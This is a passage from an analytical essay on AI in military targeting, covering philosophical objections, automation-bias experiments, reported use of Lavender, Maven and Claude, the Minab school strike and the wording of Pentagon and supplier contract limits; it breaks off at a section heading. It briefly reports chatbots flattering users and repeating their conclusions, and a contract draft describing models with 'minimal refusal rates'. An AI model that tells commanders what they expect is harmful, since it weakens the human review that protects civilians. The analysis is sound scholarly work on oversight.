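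Simpson and Müller's answer to Sparrow is convincing for machines that people design and test, which covers everything that armed forces now use. Its weak point is that the regulator works for the government that fires the weapon. The people at risk live in another country and cannot vote that government out, whereas a bridge inspector works for the public that drives over the bridge. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold governments to account, but someone would still have to count the wrongful deaths, and the published results for Maven measure speed and staffing instead. They also stress that meeting both conditions doesn't make such weapons acceptable overall, since a country that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war more readily.

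### What the people killed are owed

Another objection is to how people are killed. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they "lack morality and mortality". A year earlier, the philosopher Peter Asaro had argued that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified in the circumstances, and that nobody can delegate that duty to a machine.

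The first premise of the *dignity argument* is that killing someone denies his dignity unless the killer recognises him as a person and understands what his death means. The second is that a machine can do neither, because it has only data about him and nothing of its own to lose. The conclusion is that a machine wrongs anyone it selects and kills, even if he is an enemy soldier and the attack is lawful.

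This conclusion applies to much more than the 30 mistaken strikes. Most of the other 970 also kill people, and according to the dignity argument, the soldiers killed in them suffer the same wrong as the civilians. Neither a lower error rate nor holding someone responsible for the 30 mistakes removes that wrong, because it lies in how the decision to kill was made.

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), develops the idea for judges and doctors. A person who faces life in prison, or who learns that nobody will pay for the treatment that could save him, deserves a decision from someone who understands what is at stake in a human life. She calls this "bearing the moral weight", and she thinks its absence degrades both people, even if experts agree that the machine decided correctly. But she separates her cases from war. A doctor has a duty of care to a patient, while a soldier has no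 such duty to the enemy he is trying to kill. Anyone who applies her argument to targeting has to explain what else could create the duty.

The most damaging reply compares machines with weapons that armies already accept. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference does not consider the individuals standing there. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. They were answering Sparrow's paper of the same name, which objects that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy fighters. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins likewise note in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine should be morally much worse than being killed by a soldier.

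A defender of the dignity argument can answer that somebody did consider the artillery target, though at a distance. An officer decided to shell that position at that time because he believed enemy troops were there. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon to search a province for a month has decided much less. If so, dignity depends on how much a person decided before the attack, and a short mission against a known tank column could respect it, while a long search for individual suspects could not.

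Simpson and Müller reply that respect is partly a matter of convention. A punch in the mouth is an insult as well as an injury because a culture treats it as insulting. They expect people to get used to robots that kill, as they got used to self-checkout tills, and to feel less insulted by them over time. This reply is weaker, because people can get used to a practice that wrongs them.

A better argument is that the 20 civilians who would survive if a machine decided also have dignity. If an army insists on human judgment and 20 more civilians die as a result, it has to justify that to people like them. Some might accept a greater risk of death in return for a human decision, a preference that Simpson and Müller take seriously. But nobody has asked them, and the officials who insist on human judgment would rarely bear the risk themselves.

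Madock answers the objections together, arguing that a war fought only between machines, with no loss of life, must be permissible, so any theory that condemns autonomous weapons for lacking reasons, respect or responsibility must be false. This succeeds against a theory that condemns the weapons in every use. It barely affects the dignity argument, because that argument is about killing people and Madock's example involves no deaths.

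### Rules and reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection that better technology could not remove. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) explains that most existing objections pointed to shortcomings in the machines of the day, which engineers might one day fix. Strawser was not hostile to military technology. According to Blog of the APA, he had earlier defended drones, arguing that an army fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk.

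The three philosophers argue that a machine cannot make moral judgments, because it can only follow rules and moral judgment cannot be written down as a set of rules. For example, a rule against firing on ambulances needs an exception for one that carries ammunition to the front, and then a further exception if there are also wounded people inside. A person with good judgment recognises when a rule no longer fits without needing another rule.

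The claim that moral judgment cannot be codified is a serious problem for Arkin's governor, which relies on written prohibitions, but less of one for systems that learn from examples. Language models often recognise sarcasm, though nobody wrote down rules for recognising it. The claim therefore no longer shows that machines cannot make moral judgments, though whether a model could learn to make them from examples is an open question.

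The other argument would survive even if machines judged perfectly:

1. It matters morally whether someone who kills does so for the right reasons.
2. A machine does not act for reasons at all, because it has no beliefs or intentions of its own.
3. So there is a moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill, even if it always chooses correctly.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support the first premise with the example of a sociopathic soldier. He takes no pleasure in killing and never breaks the rules, but he is indifferent to the harm he causes. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, even though he kills only the people a decent soldier would have killed. Sending an army of machines would be like sending an army of such soldiers, because machines do not care whether their targets deserve to die.

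They treat this as one reason against autonomous weapons that a large enough benefit can outweigh. The 20 lives therefore count for something, unlike in Sparrow's argument, but there is no obvious way to tell whether 20 is enough. The argument also doesn't help to find someone to hold responsible for the 30.

One objection to the second premise is that a bullet has no reasons either. But the person who fires it does, and *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers whether an autonomous weapon's behaviour might express its commander's reasons in the same way. That is plausible when the commander knows what the weapon will attack, but less so when the order is general, because he may have good reasons for the campaign but none for a particular death he did not foresee.

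*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* claims that Sparrow's argument and the right-reasons argument both rest on an incoherent picture of the machine. If the weapon really makes decisions, it seems that it should also answer for them; otherwise, the decisions and the reasons for them belong to the people who built and sent it. But this overlooks Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. A ten-year-old boy makes real decisions but cannot fully answer for them, so the idea of a machine in the same position is coherent, though this does not show that any such machine exists.

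*When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017) argues that moral duties, such as the duty not to use one person merely to save others, bind only moral agents. A robot without consciousness is probably not a moral agent, so it should produce the best results, even if a person would be wrong to act that way. On this view, a machine that spares 20 people is doing what it should. The people who build it are still moral agents, however, and the chapter does not conclude that they may build it.

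### When the machine only advises

In a system like Maven, a person approves each strike. Suppose the 30 mistakes begin as the software's recommendations and an officer approves every one. The arguments from fewer deaths and from a tolerable rate of error still apply with little change, but they now depend on how often the officer and the software together make mistakes. Experiments can test whether people catch a machine's errors or accept them without checking.

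Sparrow did not think the responsibility gap disappears simply because an officer made the decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar signals into icons for friend and foe, and asks whether anyone can hold the pilot responsible for shooting if the icon is wrong. A human remains legally answerable, but his moral responsibility depends on what he could have checked. It is fair to hold an officer responsible for his choice if he saw the video, the intercepted message and the doubts about both. But an officer who sees a ranked list and has twenty seconds to work through it may be there mainly to take the blame.

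The dignity argument also depends on how a strike is approved. It requires someone to consider the person who is about to die, so approval is not enough if the officer sees only a code number and a score. The right-reasons argument applies least, since an officer can have reasons of his own, but they have to be of the right kind. A high score from the software can be a good reason to believe that a man is a fighter, but it does not justify killing him along with the family next door.

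That difference matters for proposals to take moral advice from AI. In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described an *artificial moral advisor*. Users tell the software which moral principles they accept. It collects the relevant facts, applies those principles without tiredness or favouritism, and recommends what to do. Users are free to reject the advice. Giubilini and Savulescu based the advisor on the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and has no bias, but the advisor's principles come from the user.

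Such an advisor could be useful at a headquarters. It might point out that a commander who refused to risk two civilians for a fuel depot in March is about to risk five for a smaller one in June. But it can only help him follow his own principles consistently. If he gives enemy civilians a tenth of the weight he gives his own side's civilians, its advice will do the same. Giubilini and Savulescu leave the choice of principles to the user because they want to help people reason for themselves, which makes sense for someone deciding how to live. But a commander is deciding about other people's lives, and the law holds him to a standard other than his personal values.

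An advisor with fixed principles would avoid this problem but create another. People normally accept facts from experts without understanding them, but it is odder to call an attack wrong or permissible without having any idea why. An officer who accepts a moral verdict without understanding the reasons for it may well do the right thing, but he cannot give the victim's relatives the reasons that Sparrow thinks they are owed.

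### Whether software can compute proportionality

Advice from software comes closest to a moral verdict when it concerns proportionality. Part of assessing proportionality is predicting harm, and software can estimate how many people are in a building and how many a given bomb would kill. These estimates can be wrong, and somebody has to decide which harms to include, but in principle they can be checked against what happened.

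Deaths and military advantage have no common unit, but a program must use one to calculate whether the expected harm from an attack is "excessive". Suppose planners rate the value of destroying a bridge at 60 points out of 100 and expect four civilian deaths. If the program deducts 10 points for each death, the total deduction is 40 points and the attack is proportionate. If it deducts 20, the total is 80 points and the attack is excessive. The facts about the bridge are the same in both cases, so the result depends on how many points the program deducts for a death, which no sensor can measure.

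Engineers could avoid specifying how to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage by training a model on commanders' past decisions, but the weighting would then be implicit in those decisions. Such a model predicts what commanders would approve, which makes their opinion the moral standard, including any habit of valuing some civilians less than others. It would also perform poorly in circumstances that the past cases lacked, such as a ceasefire due the next morning that makes destroying a bridge almost worthless.

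Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable military commander would have decided with the information available at the time. Two reasonable commanders can disagree, so the law allows for more than one right answer. A program that gives one verdict hides that disagreement from the person who has to decide.

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* defines moral judgments by their content, as judgments about what is right or good that cannot be reduced to something else. A program's verdict that "this attack would be excessive" fits this definition. The essay also describes moral judgment as the point where thought becomes practical, and the program seems to fall short of that because it has no stake in what happens next. But this matters little to the officer at the screen, who receives a moral conclusion either way. If the program did not make the judgment, the people who decided how much harm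 counts as excessive did.

Some lawyers think that commanders could set limits in advance, for instance by ordering the software to reject any attack with more than three expected civilian deaths. The limit is a human judgment. It is safer as a veto than as an approval, because rejecting an attack usually means losing a military opportunity, while an attack below the limit may still be unlawful. Even one expected death is excessive if the target has almost no military value. Software can therefore help to stop attacks on grounds that a commander has fixed beforehand, as Arkin's governor would. For the remaining attacks, it can display the expected number of deaths and the evidence behind the estimate, and leave the officer to decide whether each one is proportionate.

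## Whether human review keeps the decision human

An officer with the final say on a strike protects civilians only if he uses his own judgment. Lyngaas reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions". This could mean only that a person approves every strike, which an armed force can confirm from its own logs. It could also mean that the person judges each recommendation for himself and would probably stop a bad one. Confirming that requires measuring how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

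### How review fails

The best-known danger is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst might accept a label that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, or fail to look for a clinic because the software doesn't flag one. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite the Patriot air defence system, which killed three people in two accidents in 2003. They blame an error in the system's automated identification of aircraft and an established habit of relying on its automatic settings.

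More accurate software can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked 200 correct detections in a row has learned to expect that checking will change nothing, and a wrong detection looks much like the others. If he approves a strike based on it, news of the mistake can take weeks to reach him, and he may never find out.

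Time pressure has a similar effect. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to decide on a target recommendation from a partner's model that he cannot fully audit. He has time to read a summary but hardly enough to open the pictures and reports behind it. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles for such cases but, according to the article, no operational standard.

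Even a commander with plenty of time may start from the machine's answer. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) describes this as *anchoring*, in which early information pulls later judgments towards it. Suppose the software predicts four civilian deaths, and then drone video shows a market opening next to the target. The commander may raise the estimate to six, although he would have said fifteen if he had started from the video.

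Dorsey also warns that commanders who repeatedly follow the software's estimates may lose the ability to make their own, and with it the ability to notice when the software's are implausible. The study she cites for this loss of skill is about AI-assisted design. The same loss is plausible in targeting, but nobody seems to have measured it there.

Staff may also prefer acting to waiting. If a commander lets a missile launcher go, it may kill his own soldiers the next day and everyone will know why, whereas a mistaken strike kills strangers and the mistake may never become known. The psychological research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests the opposite preference, because people generally blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. But software can change which choice feels like inaction. When a strike package is complete and needs only a click, approving it means going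 along with the process, while stopping it takes effort and an explanation.

Dorsey's broader complaint is about using numbers to decide who must approve a strike. Several armed forces have used a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without approval from a higher level. Strikes under the limit get less attention, and the software's casualty estimate determines which strikes fall under it. If the limit is ten and the software predicts nine civilian deaths from a strike that would kill twelve, the senior officer who should have reviewed the strike never sees it.

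She therefore asks for "human(e)" judgment, which requires more than having a person operate the software. The commander has to consider the particular people at risk, the context and the reasons for the attack. She thinks judging proportionality is supposed to be difficult, so a tool that makes it feel easy removes something important. She goes too far when she claims that such software cannot deal with uncertainty, since many models attach a probability to each output.

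### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden and they had a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

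Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds where they had the chance. After AI advice, the rate was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, since people who know a little about a technology tend to overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

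The curve measures reliance on advice, which isn't always a mistake. The rate includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a tested adviser.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the survey group did so in 9.0%.

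Those percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they also count rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, the predicted rate at which people were misled was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. They could have checked the advice by looking.

Kahn and colleagues also report *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of good advice from a machine, in about 45% of rounds for both groups, and conclude that people distrust sound advice far more often than they follow bad advice. The 45% figure is doubtful because the count seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should produce about 524 rounds with AI advice,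 and the percentages are calculated from 516, nearly all of them. They acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

The cadets' better result may come from their training, but the experiment does not establish the cause. The two surveys took place three years apart, and no lives depended on the answers. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. In Maven, the software's detection usually appears first and a person then confirms it, which leaves more room for anchoring.

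*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a newer study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to real targeting by using a detailed replica of a military decision-support system. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. Adding explanations to the recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Schneier (2026) reproduces the study's summary in *AI for Military Support*.

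This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a machine proposes. But people who know researchers are studying their choices may take more care than they would at work. Aversion also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a reviewer who distrusts every recommendation will reject sound ones too. Simplistic or overly demanding explanations can also make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues.

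Australian research suggests a different failure, in which people ignore the software. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes 2024 experiments in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without image-recognition software. The software seems to have made little difference in simple scenes where participants trusted their own eyes. The Australian Army Research Centre concludes that researchers should not assume people always consider such a tool's data. People who ignore the data can't be misled by it, but they also miss any warning it contains.

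The experiments show that automation bias can be avoided and does not affect everyone, and that it varies with the person, the task and the interface. But a ten-round survey cannot reproduce the conditions of a reviewer three weeks into a war, who is tired and has seen thousands of recommendations, nearly all of which looked right.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious claims about failed review concern Israel's war in Gaza, where the Israeli army has used a system called the Gospel to recommend targets such as buildings and another called Lavender to assess people. Two Israeli outlets, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, reported on Lavender in an April 2024 investigation. According to the summary in CIGI's *AI at War*, Lavender used patterns of behaviour, social networks and other data to rate how suspicious individuals were. In the early weeks of the war, it identified about 37,000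 Palestinians as suspected militants and marked their homes as potential targets. Approvals often took under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10%.

If both figures are right, the list contained about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths, but it indicates how much work the reviewers had to do. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, 20 people working 12-hour shifts would have needed just under 26 days. The number of reviewers is an assumption, but an army at war could have found 20 more analysts, so very short reviews would have been the army's choice rather than a necessity created by the length of the list.

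The Israeli army rejected this account, denying that it used AI to identify terrorists and describing its systems as tools for analysts. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, the army's rule is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. In an article quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the legal scholar Tal Mimran calls the Gospel "a decision-support tool for commanders who may choose to disregard the recommendations".

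Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later *Washington Post* reporting, they attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Only the army's records of who opened which file, and for how long, could settle the dispute.

None of these replies shows that the review worked. Mimran describes what commanders are allowed to do, but a commander who may disregard a recommendation might never do so. If commanders knowingly accepted an error rate of one name in ten, they bear more of the responsibility and the software less, but someone still has to find the mistaken names on the list.

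The rules for approving strikes may have mattered more than the software or the time spent on review. Dorsey quotes an operator from the *+972* investigation who said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed "even without special permission" in a strike that killed 20 civilians. Under a rule like that, a careful reviewer with an hour for each file would confirm the man's identity and approve the strike.

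### The strikes on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 raised the same questions on a larger scale. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral who now works at a think tank, told CBS News in *How the military is using AI in war* that the military was processing "roughly a thousand potential targets a day" and striking most of them. He said a human was still in the loop, but AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. His figure is an outsider's estimate of the number of potential targets, which is higher than the number of strikes.

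Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did in the war, as they do on its role in Maven generally. A source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that people ran the targeting process and Claude mainly worked through intelligence reports. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* in War on the Rocks, Maven, running Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets. CBS News reported that Anthropic's terms for government customers required humans to make any decision on a military target, but the terms could not ensure that those humans had enough time to decide.

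How much time reviewers had depends on staffing, which the Pentagon has not published. If 20 reviewers each worked one 12-hour shift a day without a break, they would have 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 candidates. If two people had to check every candidate, each would have 7.2 minutes. Both figures are far longer than 20 seconds. A reviewer could compare the target's folder with a recent picture, but probably couldn't wait for a new drone flight or trace each report to its origin.

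Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly. If they spend five minutes on each of 900 simple cases, they have 99 minutes for each of the remaining 100. This works only if they can recognise a difficult case within five minutes, and the worst known mistake of the war may not have looked difficult.

On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say the strike killed at least 168 people, including over 100 children under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the building was inside the compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

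In March, the *New York Times* reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found US forces responsible. The newspaper called the strike a targeting mistake made during attacks on the base next door, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). More than 120 House Democrats then asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. CBS News could not establish whether the military had used Claude in the strike. Lyngaas wrote in May that Democrats were still pressing for answers about AI.

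The public evidence therefore neither shows nor rules out that AI chose the school. An old record that still listed the building as part of the base could have misled a human analyst working alone. Software could also have picked up the same record and passed it on with a high score. Or AI may not have been used on this target but still contributed, if the pace it made possible left nobody time to look at a current image. A person presumably approved the strike in all three cases, but the first calls for better records, the second for a check on the age of the software's data, and the third for fewer targets per reviewer.

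Critics took the issue to Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing on military AI and human rights announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission, a House body, holds hearings but cannot act on legislation. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Some former military lawyers are also concerned about speed. Gary Corn, who once advised the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the current approach was to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

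Even good review of individual strikes can allow many civilian deaths in total. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes these systems' effect on human responses from their effect on the number of lawful targets that forces can find and attack. If each of 500 strikes is lawful and is expected to kill two civilians, about 1,000 civilians will die even if no reviewer makes a mistake. Each reviewer judges only one strike, so judging the total is left to whoever sets the pace of the campaign.

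### How software could improve review

People make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, retells a case from Manson's book in which US drones killed ten civilians. The case seems not to have involved AI, and the Air Force's inspector general blamed *confirmation bias*, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what you already believe. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. More trust in the ship's combat system would have prevented those deaths. Kahn and colleagues write that the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

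AI can also give reviewers more time. The comparison of a 20-person cell with the 2,000-person operation of 2003 comes from research at Georgetown University on the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters. Kahn and colleagues, one of whom works at the Georgetown centre that did the research, write that the corps cut the time it needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. If preparing a target used to take 100 minutes and now takes one, the staff could use the other 99 to verify it. They could also use them to prepare 99 more targets, so the time saved does not by itself protect civilians.

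Supporters claim that AI reduces civilian harm. Former Pentagon officials told CBS News that it can help planners compare scenarios and minimise casualties. Dorsey, despite her criticism, accepts that these tools can sometimes help protect civilians. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* lists greater precision among the promised benefits, meaning that weapons land closer to their targets. Precision helps only when the target is the right one, and a guided missile hit a school in Minab.

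The best argument for AI in review is that it could look for reasons not to strike. War on the Rocks argues that the current form of human oversight cannot work at machine speed. It calls for governments to decide now which judgments should stay human, and to use AI to strengthen oversight. For example, a program could compare every proposed target with current maps of schools and clinics, flag a target folder whose newest picture is three years old, or detect that five reports all repeat one informant. Software is better than people at making such checks a thousand times a day.

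A language model would need careful testing before it took on this role. Ethics Unwrapped notes that chatbots tend to flatter their users and repeat their conclusions, so a commander who asks whether a building is a barracks may get the answer he expects. A second model that relies on the same outdated map as the first will miss the same school. Reviewers who come to depend on the warnings may also treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe to strike.

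Brookings argues that machines can replace human decisions when a problem is well defined and there is plenty of relevant data, but that military problems are usually ambiguous and reliable data is scarce. It concludes that as predictions become easier to produce, armed forces need more people who can decide which data to collect, which predictions to ask for and what to do with them. If that is right, an army that buys targeting software would be wrong to cut its analysts to save money.

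### What a reviewer must be able to do

For the decision to be their own, reviewers must be able to see the evidence as well as the conclusion. They need the original images with their dates, the reports behind any summary, and the number of sources that are independent of each other. The screen should also list what the system does not record. In a case like Minab, the most useful item might have been the date when someone last checked what the building was used for. Reviewers should write down their own view before the software displays a score or casualty estimate, as participants did in the aircraft experiments, so that they can compare the two.

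He must also be able to question the recommendation. For that he needs enough time, the authority to order a new picture or ask another agency, and someone to call who knows how the model fails. He also needs the skill, which he can maintain by regularly working through cases without the software. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to train personnel in order to reduce automation bias. The West Point results give some support to training, although they came from students who had seen ten pictures each.

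Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse. The system must not approve a strike automatically when time runs out, except perhaps against incoming missiles, where waiting is itself deadly. A refusal should stop the strike until somebody produces new evidence, because otherwise a planner can send the same folder to another reviewer who asks fewer questions. The reviewer should also not be penalised for refusing, and he has good reason not to refuse if his superiors judge him by the number of targets he clears.

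An armed force can test whether human review affects its decisions. Airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into baggage scans to check whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could mix 50 false targets into 1,000 real ones, with a safeguard that keeps the false ones from ever reaching a weapon. If reviewers stop 45 of the false targets, their judgment is affecting the outcome, but if they stop only five, the software is in practice making the decisions, even if a person gives final approval. The test also has to count the valid targets that reviewers reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 50 false ones.

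## Where to draw the line on AI help with attacks

Someone has to decide which recommendations an AI may make before anyone can review them. Proposals range from keeping AI out of attacks altogether to letting the armed forces use it for anything the law permits. Most are short, and their effect often depends on a single word, such as "fully", "independently" or "appropriate".

### The rules and their wording

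The strictest rule would forbid AI to help with any step of an attack. OpenAI probably came closest to it. Until 2024 its terms of service banned "military and warfare" use, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The ban covered army payroll as well as bombing. Google had a narrower pledge, which it dropped in 2025, against technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. A program that summarises text has a different principal purpose, even when an artillery officer reads the summary, so Google could have helped prepare strikes without breaking its pledge.

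A looser rule would let AI work in a headquarters but not suggest what to attack. No government or large supplier seems to have adopted one. A simple version would bar AI systems from proposing, scoring or ranking people, places or objects for attack. The consumer version of ChatGPT already behaves a little like this. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that it refuses to prioritise targets for drone strikes.

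The closest formal proposal is in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The organisation wants a moratorium on states using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until they have put safeguards in place, including human control at a speed and scale that people can cope with. The proposal leaves open when an output counts as the "basis" of a decision. If an officer read an AI summary of radio traffic and then watched an hour of drone video before approving a strike, it would be hard to tell which one the decision was based on.

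The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* already requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate autonomous weapons must also act with "appropriate care", according to the department's summary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 white paper in which US officials called "appropriate" a "flexible term", because no fixed level of judgment suits every case. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons, but it makes senior officials responsible for overseeing how the Pentagon develops, tests and uses them.

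For attack planning, the directive's scope matters more than its wording. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, and any system that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover an unarmed reconnaissance drone that finds a target, or software that ranks targets on a screen, which is not normally a weapon system.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update's aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability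 to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for only tightening the definitions, because people routinely confuse categories such as semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the January 2023 version is still the one to use.

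Anthropic asked the Pentagon for a contract that ruled out using its models in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). The Pentagon refused and turned to other suppliers. Excluding only "fully" autonomous weapons could still allow a weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it.

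OpenAI accepted broader terms with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* reproduces a clause that lets the military use the system "for all lawful purposes", with two exceptions. The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also may not take over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules.

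OpenAI also announced three red lines, one of which is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract clause is weaker than this unconditional red line because it applies only where some other rule already requires human control. The directive, which is the Pentagon's main policy on the subject, calls for human *judgment*. A government lawyer could therefore argue that it doesn't require human *control*, in which case the clause would forbid very little.

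OpenAI claims that the contract locks in current law on autonomous weapons, so that later changes to the law would not loosen its restrictions. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) dispute this in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, citing the published clause, 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and a classic treatise on contract law. The wording gives them some support. The contract cites the directive by its date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to law and policy without a date.

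Outsiders cannot check the rest of the contract. In March 2026 OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, wrote that she did not feel "obligated to share contract language", as The Intercept (2026) reported. The Intercept later obtained a version of the contract through a lawsuit, but the government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section.

The lawsuit also produced a document that describes OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they rarely decline a request. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon now call it a draft and deny that the final contract contains those words. If a model rarely refuses requests, the contract's written terms become the main limit on its use.

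Less is publicly known about Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which belongs to SpaceX. In July 2025 both signed prototype contracts with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced that Google, SpaceX and several other companies would supply its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes that they accepted the same terms as OpenAI.

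There is better evidence for SpaceX, which had already agreed to military use in any lawful context, according to To Vima's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report. However, Newsmax cites a person familiar with one supplier's contract who said it requires human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Newsmax does not name the supplier.

The loosest rule, an all-lawful-uses clause with no exceptions, still excludes some uses, because the law of war forbids indiscriminate weapons whether or not they contain AI. But that law sets no explicit limit on where in the targeting cycle software may help, so a supplier who agrees to all lawful uses agrees to help at every stage. The supplier also accepts the customer's reading of the law, at least until a court or Congress disagrees. According to Newsmax, Hegseth demanded permission for any use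 that *the Pentagon* deemed lawful.

### One strike under seven rules

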